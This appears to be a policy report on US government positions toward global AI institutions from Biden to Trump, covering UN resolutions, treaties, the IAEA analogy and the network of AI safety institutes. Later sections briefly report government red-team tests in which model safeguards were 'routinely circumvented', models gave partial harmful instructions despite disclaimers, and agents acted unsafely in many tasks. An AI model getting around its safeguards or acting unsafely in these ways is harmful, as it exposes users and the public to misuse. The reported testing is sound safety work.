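# United States government positions on global AI institutions from Biden to Trump

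## What a global AI institution could do, and who decides the American position

Global AI institutions are the standing international arrangements through which governments deal with artificial intelligence. Some are forums that only hold meetings. Others exist only as proposals, the most ambitious of which would have inspectors check how companies and states train their models. The American position strongly affects all of them because the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against about 15 percent for China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) takes those figures from the first report of a United Nations panel of scientists.

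American policy on global AI institutions changed after Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. Biden's administration signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. In 2024 it led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The second Trump administration declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the administration rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the speech as the sharper break because American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance in Paris. Party alone does not explain the change, since Trump's first administration endorsed the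 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI a year later.

### Four functions in rising order of power

The word "institution" covers bodies with very little in common. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions that an international AI body might perform. Some, like joint safety research, require governments to contribute money more than to give up sovereignty. Four functions are enough to judge how much a government gives up by joining.

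The least demanding function of a global AI institution is to convene governments, giving them a place to meet, an agenda and a date for the next meeting. One example is the UN Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting on AI governance. All 193 UN member states could take part in its first full session, in Geneva in July 2026, without binding themselves to anything.

A global institution that assesses evidence requires a little more from governments. Experts review the science on a technology and publish what it can establish, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Governments still make every decision, but an authoritative finding that a risk is real can embarrass a government that does nothing about it. This is one reason such bodies attract political fights, and Ho and colleagues list politicization among the main challenges for an expert commission on AI.

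A standard-setting body writes rules for others to follow, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel. Many standards are formally voluntary, but they can become binding once national regulators copy them into law or large buyers write them into contracts. Ho and colleagues doubted that a standard-setting body could easily keep up with AI.

The last functions are inspection and enforcement, for which the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments founded it in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit its military use. It has 178 member states and a 35-country board, with 13 seats for countries that have advanced nuclear technology. Its inspectors look for secret nuclear facilities and report to the board, which can take a case of non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The IAEA is the strongest of the familiar models, but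 it has no authority to act against a state directly, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out. It supplies information to its members and to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

An IAEA-style agency for AI would be a body created by treaty, with its own staff and powers to inspect. What it would inspect is less obvious than with uranium, because a trained model is a file that can easily be copied. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers critics who call AI too intangible for inspection by pointing out that training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes hugely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes building part of the inspection into the chips, which would certify compliance locally, while an international body would audit contested cases.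 These are still only proposals. Most scholars who borrow from the IAEA also stress how far the two fields differ, according to the literature review in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). One political difference is that governments after 1945 had seen the destruction of Hiroshima, and nothing has yet produced the same agreement about the dangers of AI.

| Arrangement | Convenes governments | Assesses evidence | Sets standards | Inspects or enforces |
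|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration (such as Bletchley, 2023) | Yes | No | Broad principles only | No |
| UN scientific panel (40 experts) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Safety-institute network (government AI testing bodies) | Yes | Yes, by testing models | Shared testing methods, voluntary | No |
| IAEA (nuclear technology) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inspects; the Security Council decides on enforcement |

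No worldwide AI body has anything to put in the last column.

### Who speaks for the United States

The President has the final word on foreign policy. Trump's public position in September 2026 was to leave AI "exactly where it is." *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump's statement leaves much of the policy undecided, and several offices compete to shape it.

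The State Department conducts diplomacy, and other agencies must by law consult the Secretary of State before they conclude a binding international agreement. The department also runs Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. At the coalition's second summit, in June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported this as a rejection of any global framework. The department also includes the US mission to the UN in New York, whose diplomats follow instructions from Washington when they negotiate the wording of resolutions and cast the American vote.

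The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has represented the United States most visibly at the UN. Its director, Kratsios, gave the Security Council speech, and one of his senior advisers, Katie Strickland, spoke for the United States in Geneva in July 2026. But OSTP has few powers of its own, and the Commerce Department holds many of the important ones. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates frontier models. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who described OSTP as a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory authority. The source may have been a rival, and a White House spokesperson dismissed the account of a rift as "fake news," but Commerce does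 have powers that OSTP lacks.

Treasury's role is less expected. Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's talks with China on AI safety and national security, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). Treasury also has a domestic role. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order put Treasury in the lead alongside two security agencies, with Commerce's standards institute only consulting.

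In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Days earlier, he had ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence." The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) names four of its leaders, none of them from State, Commerce or OSTP. The force has 120 days, so its recommendations may not arrive before early 2027. It also has to settle a disagreement over oversight of new models. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while the outside adviser David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that might slow developers down.

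These fights are mostly about domestic rules, and the American position abroad has been steadier. Before a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina in September 2026, a White House official said that the United States would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026) observed in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington was offering no rules of its own in exchange. The administration was then debating whether to set up a domestic AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers. Three weeks later, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body for AI. Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States did not join them.

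### Treaty, executive agreement, declaration

How long an American commitment lasts depends a lot on its legal form. *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, distinguishes three forms.

In American usage, a treaty is a binding international agreement that the executive branch negotiates, two thirds of the Senate approves and the President ratifies. International law uses the word for any binding agreement between states. Treaties in the American sense have made up less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the Second World War era.

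An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but it does not need a two-thirds Senate vote. Congress has authorized most of these agreements by statute, and others rest on an earlier treaty. A "sole" executive agreement rests only on the President's own constitutional powers, so it can cover only matters within those powers.

A non-binding declaration creates no legal duty, but it can create political pressure to comply and sometimes serves as the first draft of a binding text. The US government praised the "flexibility" of non-binding instruments and their "minimal procedural or other requirements" in a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

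The State Department weighs eight factors when choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement, and these leave it wide discretion. By custom, arms control agreements go to the Senate as treaties (Brookings, 2020). Most senators would probably see an AI agency with inspectors as arms control, so joining one would require 67 votes in a full chamber. But membership in a standing international body does not always require two thirds of the Senate. Congress took the United States into the World Health Organization by ordinary legislation.

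A new president can drop a declaration or a sole executive agreement without anyone's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* gives the accepted reasoning that a president who has the authority to make a commitment alone can also end it alone. Agreements that rest on a statute can be harder to leave, because Congress may write exit terms into the law, as it did by requiring one year's notice to leave the World Health Organization. Even a ratified treaty is less secure than it might seem, because the Constitution sets out a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them.

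Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal without submitting either to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump left both in his first term. *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan, 2018) examines the law behind both cases.

A later president could easily drop most of what Biden's government agreed to on AI. Even the Council of Europe treaty does not come into force for the United States through signature alone. The same weakness applies to Trump's own arrangements. The founding declaration of Pax Silica is also non-binding, so his successor could abandon it just as easily.

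### How the agency idea reached Washington

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony on rules for AI from witnesses including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Marcus told the senators that he had proposed an international agency for AI in *The Economist*. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said that a new American agency could govern American companies but not what came from outside, and asked how anyone would give an international body the authority to regulate everyone fairly. Marcus replied that this was probably over his pay grade, but argued that companies would want such a body too, because the alternative is training a separate model for each of 190 countries (Hendrix 2023). Altman supported the idea, though he conceded that it sounded naive. He cited the IAEA as precedent and suggested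 that the United States could use its power over the chip supply chain to bring other countries along. Nobody in that exchange mentioned the two-thirds Senate vote needed to approve a treaty. The senators were more enthusiastic about a federal agency than an international one, and the law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal one. Two months later, Ho and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, outlined an international organization that would set standards for advanced AI and possibly monitor compliance.

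### Timeline

- **May 2023:** Altman and Marcus call for an international AI body at a Senate hearing.
- **November 2023:** The United States signs the Bletchley Declaration in Britain.
- **March 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts an American-led resolution on AI by consensus.
- **November 2024:** The safety-institute network starts work in San Francisco.
- **February 2025:** The United States declines to sign the Paris summit declaration.
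- **August 2025:** The General Assembly creates the UN scientific panel and the UN Global Dialogue by consensus.
- **September 2025:** Kratsios rejects "centralized control" of AI at the Security Council.
- **December 2025:** The State Department launches Pax Silica.
- **July 2026:** The UN Global Dialogue holds its first full session in Geneva, with an OSTP adviser speaking for Washington.
- **September 2026:** The United States asks G20 members to create no new AI oversight bodies, and proposes to China a channel for reporting AI incidents.
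- **December 2026:** G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami, with the United States as host.

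## The Biden administration at the United Nations and in treaty talks

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on July 18, 2023, two months after Altman and Marcus proposed an international AI agency to the Senate. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern the technology. The UN text of his speech lists the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization among the models. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, who spoke later for the United States, did not respond to the idea. According to the UN record, he thanked Guterres for his insights, described voluntary guidelines for American companies, and asked other countries to endorse an American declaration on military AI.

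Until they left office in January 2025, Biden's diplomats mostly promoted shared principles and resisted new institutions, although in September 2024 they accepted two that they had opposed that spring. Only one of the five main texts could become legally binding on the United States, and none provides for inspectors.

| Text | Legal force | Place on the scale of four functions | What the United States did |
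|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | None | Broad standards, with some meetings | Wrote it and sought endorsements |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | None | Broad standards | Drafted it and led the talks |
| China's General Assembly resolution (July 2024) | None | None of the four; encourages training and aid | Joined the consensus after winning changes |
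| Council of Europe AI convention (September 2024) | Binds countries that ratify it | Standards, with meetings of the parties | Signed it but did not ratify it under Biden |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | None | Convenes governments and assesses evidence | Resisted new bodies, then joined the consensus |

### What officials said about enforcement

The fullest public account of the administration's thinking comes from the November 2023 testimony of Nathaniel Fick, then the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy. The transcript was published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). Ben Cardin, the committee's chairman, asked whether the United States would rely on its own example or look for "more enforceable ways to establish international guardrails." Fick answered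 that the United States should innovate faster than its rivals, deny them the most advanced chips, and build norms with a broad coalition. He did not expect adversaries to obey the norms, but he argued that a country that broke them would be violating an accepted standard, so Washington could criticize it with more authority.

Senator Bob Menendez asked how anyone would enforce an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Fick agreed that inspection and enforcement were the right questions and referred him to colleagues elsewhere in the department.

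Fick came closest to arguing against inspections when Senator Jim Risch doubted that China or Russia would comply voluntarily with anything. Fick replied that controlling access to AI software is "somewhere between very difficult and impossible." North Korea had built nuclear weapons despite poverty and sanctions, he said, and sophisticated software is a lot easier to develop. This is a serious objection to any agency that would try to keep track of models. It is a weaker objection to proposals to monitor chips and large training runs, and Fick himself was counting on chip controls to hold rivals back.

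Fick also told Senator Todd Young that governments should use existing organizations and avoid setting up new secretariats. Young had asked how the United States would bring different countries' AI policies together, and Fick was arguing against a new club of "techno democracies," not a UN inspectorate. His complaint about overhead and extra meetings would also apply to a UN agency, however. He defended voluntary commitments by AI companies as a first step that was quick to agree and harmless to innovation. When asked in writing whether the G7's voluntary code for AI developers would lead to anything enforceable, the department answered that domestic regulation might include enforceable rules, which could then inform international discussions.

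Neither Fick nor DeLaurentis rejected an IAEA-style agency by name, so the administration's position has to be inferred from its actions, which suggest it did not favor one. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI did not settle the question either. It gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for international AI governance, including an approach to the UN and the G7. The deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

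### The American resolution of March 2024

The United States drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on March 21, 2024, as resolution 78/265. It had 123 co-sponsors besides the United States, according to PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024).

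The resolution links AI to the UN's development goals and asks governments to protect human rights when they design and use it. It also calls for more open-source AI, as UNA-NCA (2024), a Washington association of UN supporters, noted. Its strictest clause, quoted by GZERO Media (2024), commits members to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. But the resolution is not binding and creates no body to interpret that clause, so each government judges its own systems. That probably helps explain why governments with very different records on surveillance all accepted it.

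The United States worked hard for this consensus. A week before the adoption, Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield presented the draft to reporters on behalf of the European Union and 54 governments, including her own, in a statement published by the United Nations (2024). She had been working since December to win over China, which signed on as a co-sponsor at the last minute. Her team took comments from 120 countries. Developing countries won language on threats to jobs, and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access to AI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). DW quoted Thomas-Greenfield calling the result "just the first step."

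In her *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (2024), Kamala Harris said that AI "requires global action" and that a common set of understandings should guide all nations. A month later, American diplomats privately told other governments not to take this as support for a larger UN role, though her statement could easily be read that way.

### The confidential paper of April 2024

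Guterres had set up an advisory body of experts on AI in October 2023. At a briefing for governments in March 2024 the experts proposed several new institutions:

- a scientific panel that would report every six months and warn of emerging risks
- a high-level group that would meet once a year to discuss governance
- a forum outside the UN to harmonize technical standards
- a global fund with $10 billion in start-up money
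- a small AI office in the UN secretariat

By the spring of 2024, the UN's own advisers had set aside the strongest option, an agency modeled on the IAEA, as premature. The United States was by then arguing against much weaker options.

The United States replied with a confidential paper for other governments, parts of which Lynch (2024) published in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. "Any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature," the diplomats wrote. Taken literally, this includes an inspection agency. The diplomats acknowledged that the UN has a unique role in building consensus, but denied that it should be at the center of international work on AI. They also warned that the March resolution "should not be misconstrued as identifying gaps" for new UN agencies to fill.

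The administration's public tone was milder. Chris Lu, the American ambassador overseeing the talks, told Lynch that the United States was "actively reviewing" the proposals to make sure they strengthened rather than duplicated existing UN bodies.

The paper mainly argued against duplicating existing work. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI for food security, the World Meteorological Organization could study it for weather forecasting, and two existing forums already discussed digital policy. This argument is sensible for individual uses of AI, but it doesn't address dangers that belong to no single field, such as a frontier model that its developers cannot control. Neither agency was an obvious place to study those dangers. The American diplomats also doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions, and thought this might make the panel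 counterproductive. Disagreement among experts is a real problem for such a panel, but it could still publish the range of their views.

A deeper worry was government control. The United States and its allies wanted companies, engineers and civil society to help write digital rules, while a Chinese diplomat said in April that the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance." In June, China and a bloc of more than 130 developing countries proposed amendments to the planned Global Digital Compact that would give governments a "leading role" in running the internet. *Who will control the internet?* (Lynch, 2024) reports that more than 30 internet pioneers, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, protested in an open letter. Their main concern, though, was the internet, over which a panel of scientists would have no power. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on free expression,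 told Lynch that it was "not a terrible idea" for the UN to gather the latest research on AI. He worried more that governance run from UN headquarters would politicize technical decisions.

### China's resolution and the Global Digital Compact

On July 1, 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries to build and use AI. It too is non-binding and passed by consensus, with over 140 sponsors, according to Fortune (2024). Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) does not list the United States among the original sponsors. The United States had misgivings about the draft, but Lynch reports that it came to support the resolution after China added emphasis on human rights, removed criticism of unilateral sanctions, and changed a passage that gave the UN a central role in governing AI. The final text gives the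 UN system "an important role to play in AI capacity-building," according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), and requests recommendations from the Secretary-General.

The United States conceded little in the resolution, which encourages governments to share knowledge and money but doesn't oblige Washington to pay for anything or loosen its export controls. The resolution also leaves out military AI, as the American Society of International Law noted. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role but also urged Washington to lift its technology sanctions, according to the state-owned China Daily.

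The Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, was harder for the United States to limit. The *Contribution of the United States of America for the Global Digital Compact*, written early in the process, called for an "appropriately scoped" document of shared principles. It proposed the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN meeting open to companies and engineers as well as governments, as a key place for follow-up. It also said the section on AI should favor a risk-based approach and respect different national systems.

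The April 2024 draft went much further, with a scientific panel on AI and a global fund, although the fund's start-up target was now $100 million. By July, negotiators had dropped the fund and postponed a decision on the AI office, but they had kept the scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The United States, China and Russia were among the governments that rejected a later draft that month.

UN members adopted the compact by consensus on September 22, according to CCIA (2024), an American technology trade association. The compact committed them to creating the UN scientific panel and the UN Global Dialogue. The United States accepted two of the kinds of institution it had called premature five months earlier. Doing so carried little risk, because neither body would write binding rules or inspect anyone. Washington had also won on other points. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet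 to Russia and China for Now* counts the compact's commitment to human rights law as a victory for the Western side. Refusing the compact would also have been awkward for Biden, because it would have aligned the United States with Russia and Argentina, which dissociated themselves from it.

### The military declaration and the European treaty

The United States had more control over the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which it wrote and first published in February 2023. Governments that endorse the declaration take on no legal obligations. DeLaurentis told the Security Council that, under the declaration, military use of AI must be accountable to a human chain of command, and governments should try to limit accidents and unintended bias. At the Senate hearing, Fick said one of the declaration's foundations was the belief that lethal systems need "a human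 in the loop." This goes further than accountability, because a commander can be accountable for a weapon that selects its targets without anyone approving each one.

The endorsing governments met in Maryland in March 2024 to discuss how to apply the declaration. By the end of that year, more than 50 countries had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration sets broad standards but has no way to check whether militaries follow them, so it depends on each military's willingness to comply.

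The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, was the exception to the Biden administration's preference for non-binding texts. The United States signed it on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the European Union, and lets outside countries join some of its treaties.

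Countries that ratify the convention promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". This choice suited the United States, where the administration relied heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies. The convention does not cover national defense, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. A conference of the parties monitors how countries apply it, but each country supervises itself, without international inspectors.

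Biden never ratified the convention. His administration therefore left office without having accepted a single binding international duty specific to AI.

### The countries left outside

Critics of this approach argued that a few rich countries were writing the rules. Before the March resolution, the main international initiatives on AI came from groups such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD. In its final report of September 2024, the UN advisory body looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none. An earlier draft that Lynch obtained said that "equity demands that more voices play meaningful roles" in decisions about AI. At the Security Council in July 2023, China's ambassador had made a related complaint about the "exclusive small clubs" of certain developed countries, though he was objecting mostly to restrictions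 on technology. China also had its own reasons to prefer the UN, where it could count on many allies.

The administration answered that small groups would start the work and others could join later. Fick told the Senate that he wanted a common framework among allies, "as inclusive as possible" of countries in the middle. In Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with ‘every country around the world’* (2024), Seth Center, another State Department official, said that AI safety "truly needs to be a global conversation." The March resolution was the best evidence for this answer, since developing countries changed its text and every UN member accepted it. But most of the practical work took place in smaller groups, including the safety-institute network that started in November 2024.

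The administration also offered money and access to technology. In September 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said his department would work with Congress to provide $15 million for AI projects serving the UN's development goals. Fick said that private investors had added several times as much. The department separately expected to spend at least $7.5 million over five years on the responsible use and governance of AI abroad. The UN experts had asked for a fund of $10 billion. That was never realistic, but even the April draft's $100 million in voluntary contributions was several times larger than Blinken's $15 million.

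For the UN's annual gathering in September 2024, Blinken planned an event with companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Fick as explaining that the administration wanted AI to spread globally without reaching troublemakers. Such partnerships could help countries use American AI but gave them no say in the rules governing it. The UN Global Dialogue was the new forum that offered every government a seat, and American diplomats had argued throughout the spring that it was too early for such a forum.

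## The network of AI safety institutes

In the spring of 2024, while American diplomats were telling other governments that new UN bodies for AI were premature, the Commerce Department was preparing an international body of its own, a network of government safety institutes that test AI models and compare their methods. The network fitted the administration's preferences as Fick had described them to the Senate. It needed no treaty, started among allies, and left every government free to ignore the results.

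### Two institutes and a statement of intent

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. TIME reported that both wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves. Without that capacity, a government has to rely on what developers choose to tell it.

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) formally opened in February 2024 (Jackson, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, 2024). It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its staff would do research, test models and write guidance. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, expected these three kinds of work to reinforce one another (CSIS, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024).

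The US AISI could not demand access to a model. It relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and signed them with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Because it had no basis in statute, a new Commerce Secretary could reshape it with an announcement. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to authorize it by law.

In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would develop tests together. By November the institutes had preliminary results from a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the model's release, they had tested its biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at writing software, and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Both found that the safeguards could be "routinely circumvented," which matched earlier research on other models.

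The network extended this kind of cooperation to a larger group. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it on May 21, 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, where governments also signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The signatories hoped for "complementarity and interoperability" among their institutes, meaning a sensible division of work and test results that others could use. They set no specific goals or procedures and only listed what cooperation "may include," such as coordinating research and developing tests together. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become founding members of the network. Kenya became the last founding member that September.

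Shortly before the launch, CSIS argued for taking part. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems but does not define either word in technical terms. If the institutes agreed on definitions and tests, governments could all measure systems the same way while each still chose how strict to be. Companies would not have to prove a product safe in a different way for each government, and the institutes could avoid repeating each other's research.

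CSIS also thought that belonging to the network would serve the national interest by helping the United States influence what the EU required of American AI developers. The EU's AI Office, another member, had to produce codes of practice for developers of frontier models by May 2025, and almost all of those developers were American.

### The San Francisco meeting

The network met for the first time in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. The Commerce and State departments hosted the meeting together, and the US AISI took the chair. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work:

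- research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI
- common practices for testing models, possibly including joint tests
- shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret test results
- information and technical tools for countries at every level of development

The members qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no institute has to share a result it wants to withhold. They also agreed on six qualities that risk assessments should have, including reproducibility.

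At the same time, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Their main worries included fraud and child sexual abuse material. According to the launch fact sheet (NIST, 2024), the United States offered $3.8 million, the Knight Foundation $3 million, South Korea $1.8 million and Australia about $1.4 million. The Omidyar Network and a safety fund backed by AI developers added smaller amounts.

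The total includes only one year of the Australian and Korean money. The full four-year Korean pledge was $7.2 million, nearly twice the American one. The American money was also less focused on synthetic content research. It was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency, and fund several kinds of AI work in the agency's partner countries, including this research. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

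### The first joint test

In October and November 2024, engineers from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They wanted to find out what happens when several governments test one model, not whether the model had dangerous abilities. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) describes the results.

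On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, Singapore's engineers first measured a score of 89.9 percent, against 94.8 percent for the British and 96.4 percent for the Americans. All three teams had given the model eight worked examples, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the engineers traced the differences to the limits each team had set on the length of the model's answers and the way each team's software extracted the final answer from the text. With those settings aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

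A second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognize when the passage doesn't contain the answer, instead of inventing one. The American team measured a score of 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. This time the gap came from differences in the instructions given to the model, not from a bug. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams had kept theirs basic.

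The US AISI alone ran the multilingual test, which covered fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

The nine-point gap between the London and Washington scores matters for any future agreement that sets limits on AI. If governments agreed to require special safeguards for every model above a certain score, the same model could be covered in one country and exempt in another because the examiners had worded their instructions differently. This is a good reason to agree on methods of measurement before writing rules.

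### What Raimondo wanted, and why China was outside

Raimondo presented the network as coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners." In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), she added that safety, security and trust should underpin "the rules of the road on AI." In San Francisco she argued that safety would not hold industry back. "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption," she told the delegates, adding that adoption leads to more innovation. Her department also hoped the network would prevent "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation."

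Rivalry is the most likely reason for China's absence, though the founding documents give none. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned in a recorded message to the meeting against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road." China had no safety institute, but that alone would not have kept it out, since the network admitted Australia, France and Kenya before any of them had announced one.

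A drawback of leaving China out was that some of the models most worth testing would now come from outside the network. On the first day of the meeting, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that seemed to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning.

### From safety institute to standards center

The network was two months old when Trump took office. Its members had planned their early work around the Paris summit of February 2025, but Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported before the summit, citing three unnamed sources, that the American delegation led by Vice President JD Vance would include no technical staff from the US AISI. The White House's account is consistent with that report, since the two officials its spokesperson named to Reuters, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, both worked for OSTP.

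In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center stayed inside NIST and continued to test models, so its work changed less than its goals. Under Biden, one of the institute's three goals was to support "institutions, communities, and coordination around AI safety," according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Lutnick's list, as summarized in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, put more weight on national security and competition. CAISI would look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and assess how widely people were adopting foreign AI.

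CAISI also received the diplomatic task of representing the United States abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." NIST's web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes this wording, next to a promise to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

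Lutnick's instructions were less of a break with Biden's policy than they sound. Raimondo's department had already worried about a patchwork of foreign rules, and CSIS had recommended the network partly as a way to influence European rules. But Biden's officials expected to address this by agreeing with other governments on what safety requires, while Lutnick treats foreign regulation mainly as something to keep off American products.

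### Joint tests without the Americans

The network had published three joint tests by October 2026, and the American role shrank with each one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what every institute did in each test.

| Joint test | What the institutes tested | Who led | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model on math, reading and 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore | Joint leader, ran tests |
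| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages, and cyber capabilities | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (cyber) | Comments on the cyber analysis |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | Singapore (leaks and fraud), Britain (cyber) | None |

In the multilingual part of the February 2025 test, Singapore's institute gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models, one from the French company Mistral and one from Google. Institutes whose staff spoke the languages checked the results and found that the models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. Neither *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on that part, nor the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the United States among the participants. Adan and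 colleagues found a small American contribution to the cyber part, though they rate the evidence for it as low. The limited American role cannot be attributed entirely to Trump, because Australia published its page three weeks after his inauguration and much of the work must have begun under Biden.

The American absence from the July 2025 test is clearer, because *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists every founding member except the United States, where most of the leading developers were based. The test was the network's largest and covered AI agents, which companies were then starting to deploy. Agents carry out tasks with software tools and can do more harm than a chatbot that only answers questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes a set of about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. One of the two models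 acted safely in at most 57 percent of the tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35 percent. Rates had reached about 99 percent in the earlier test of conversations, although the models and tasks were different. The institutes also tried using AI models as judges, which disagreed with human reviewers about a quarter of the time.

### A new name and a British coordinator

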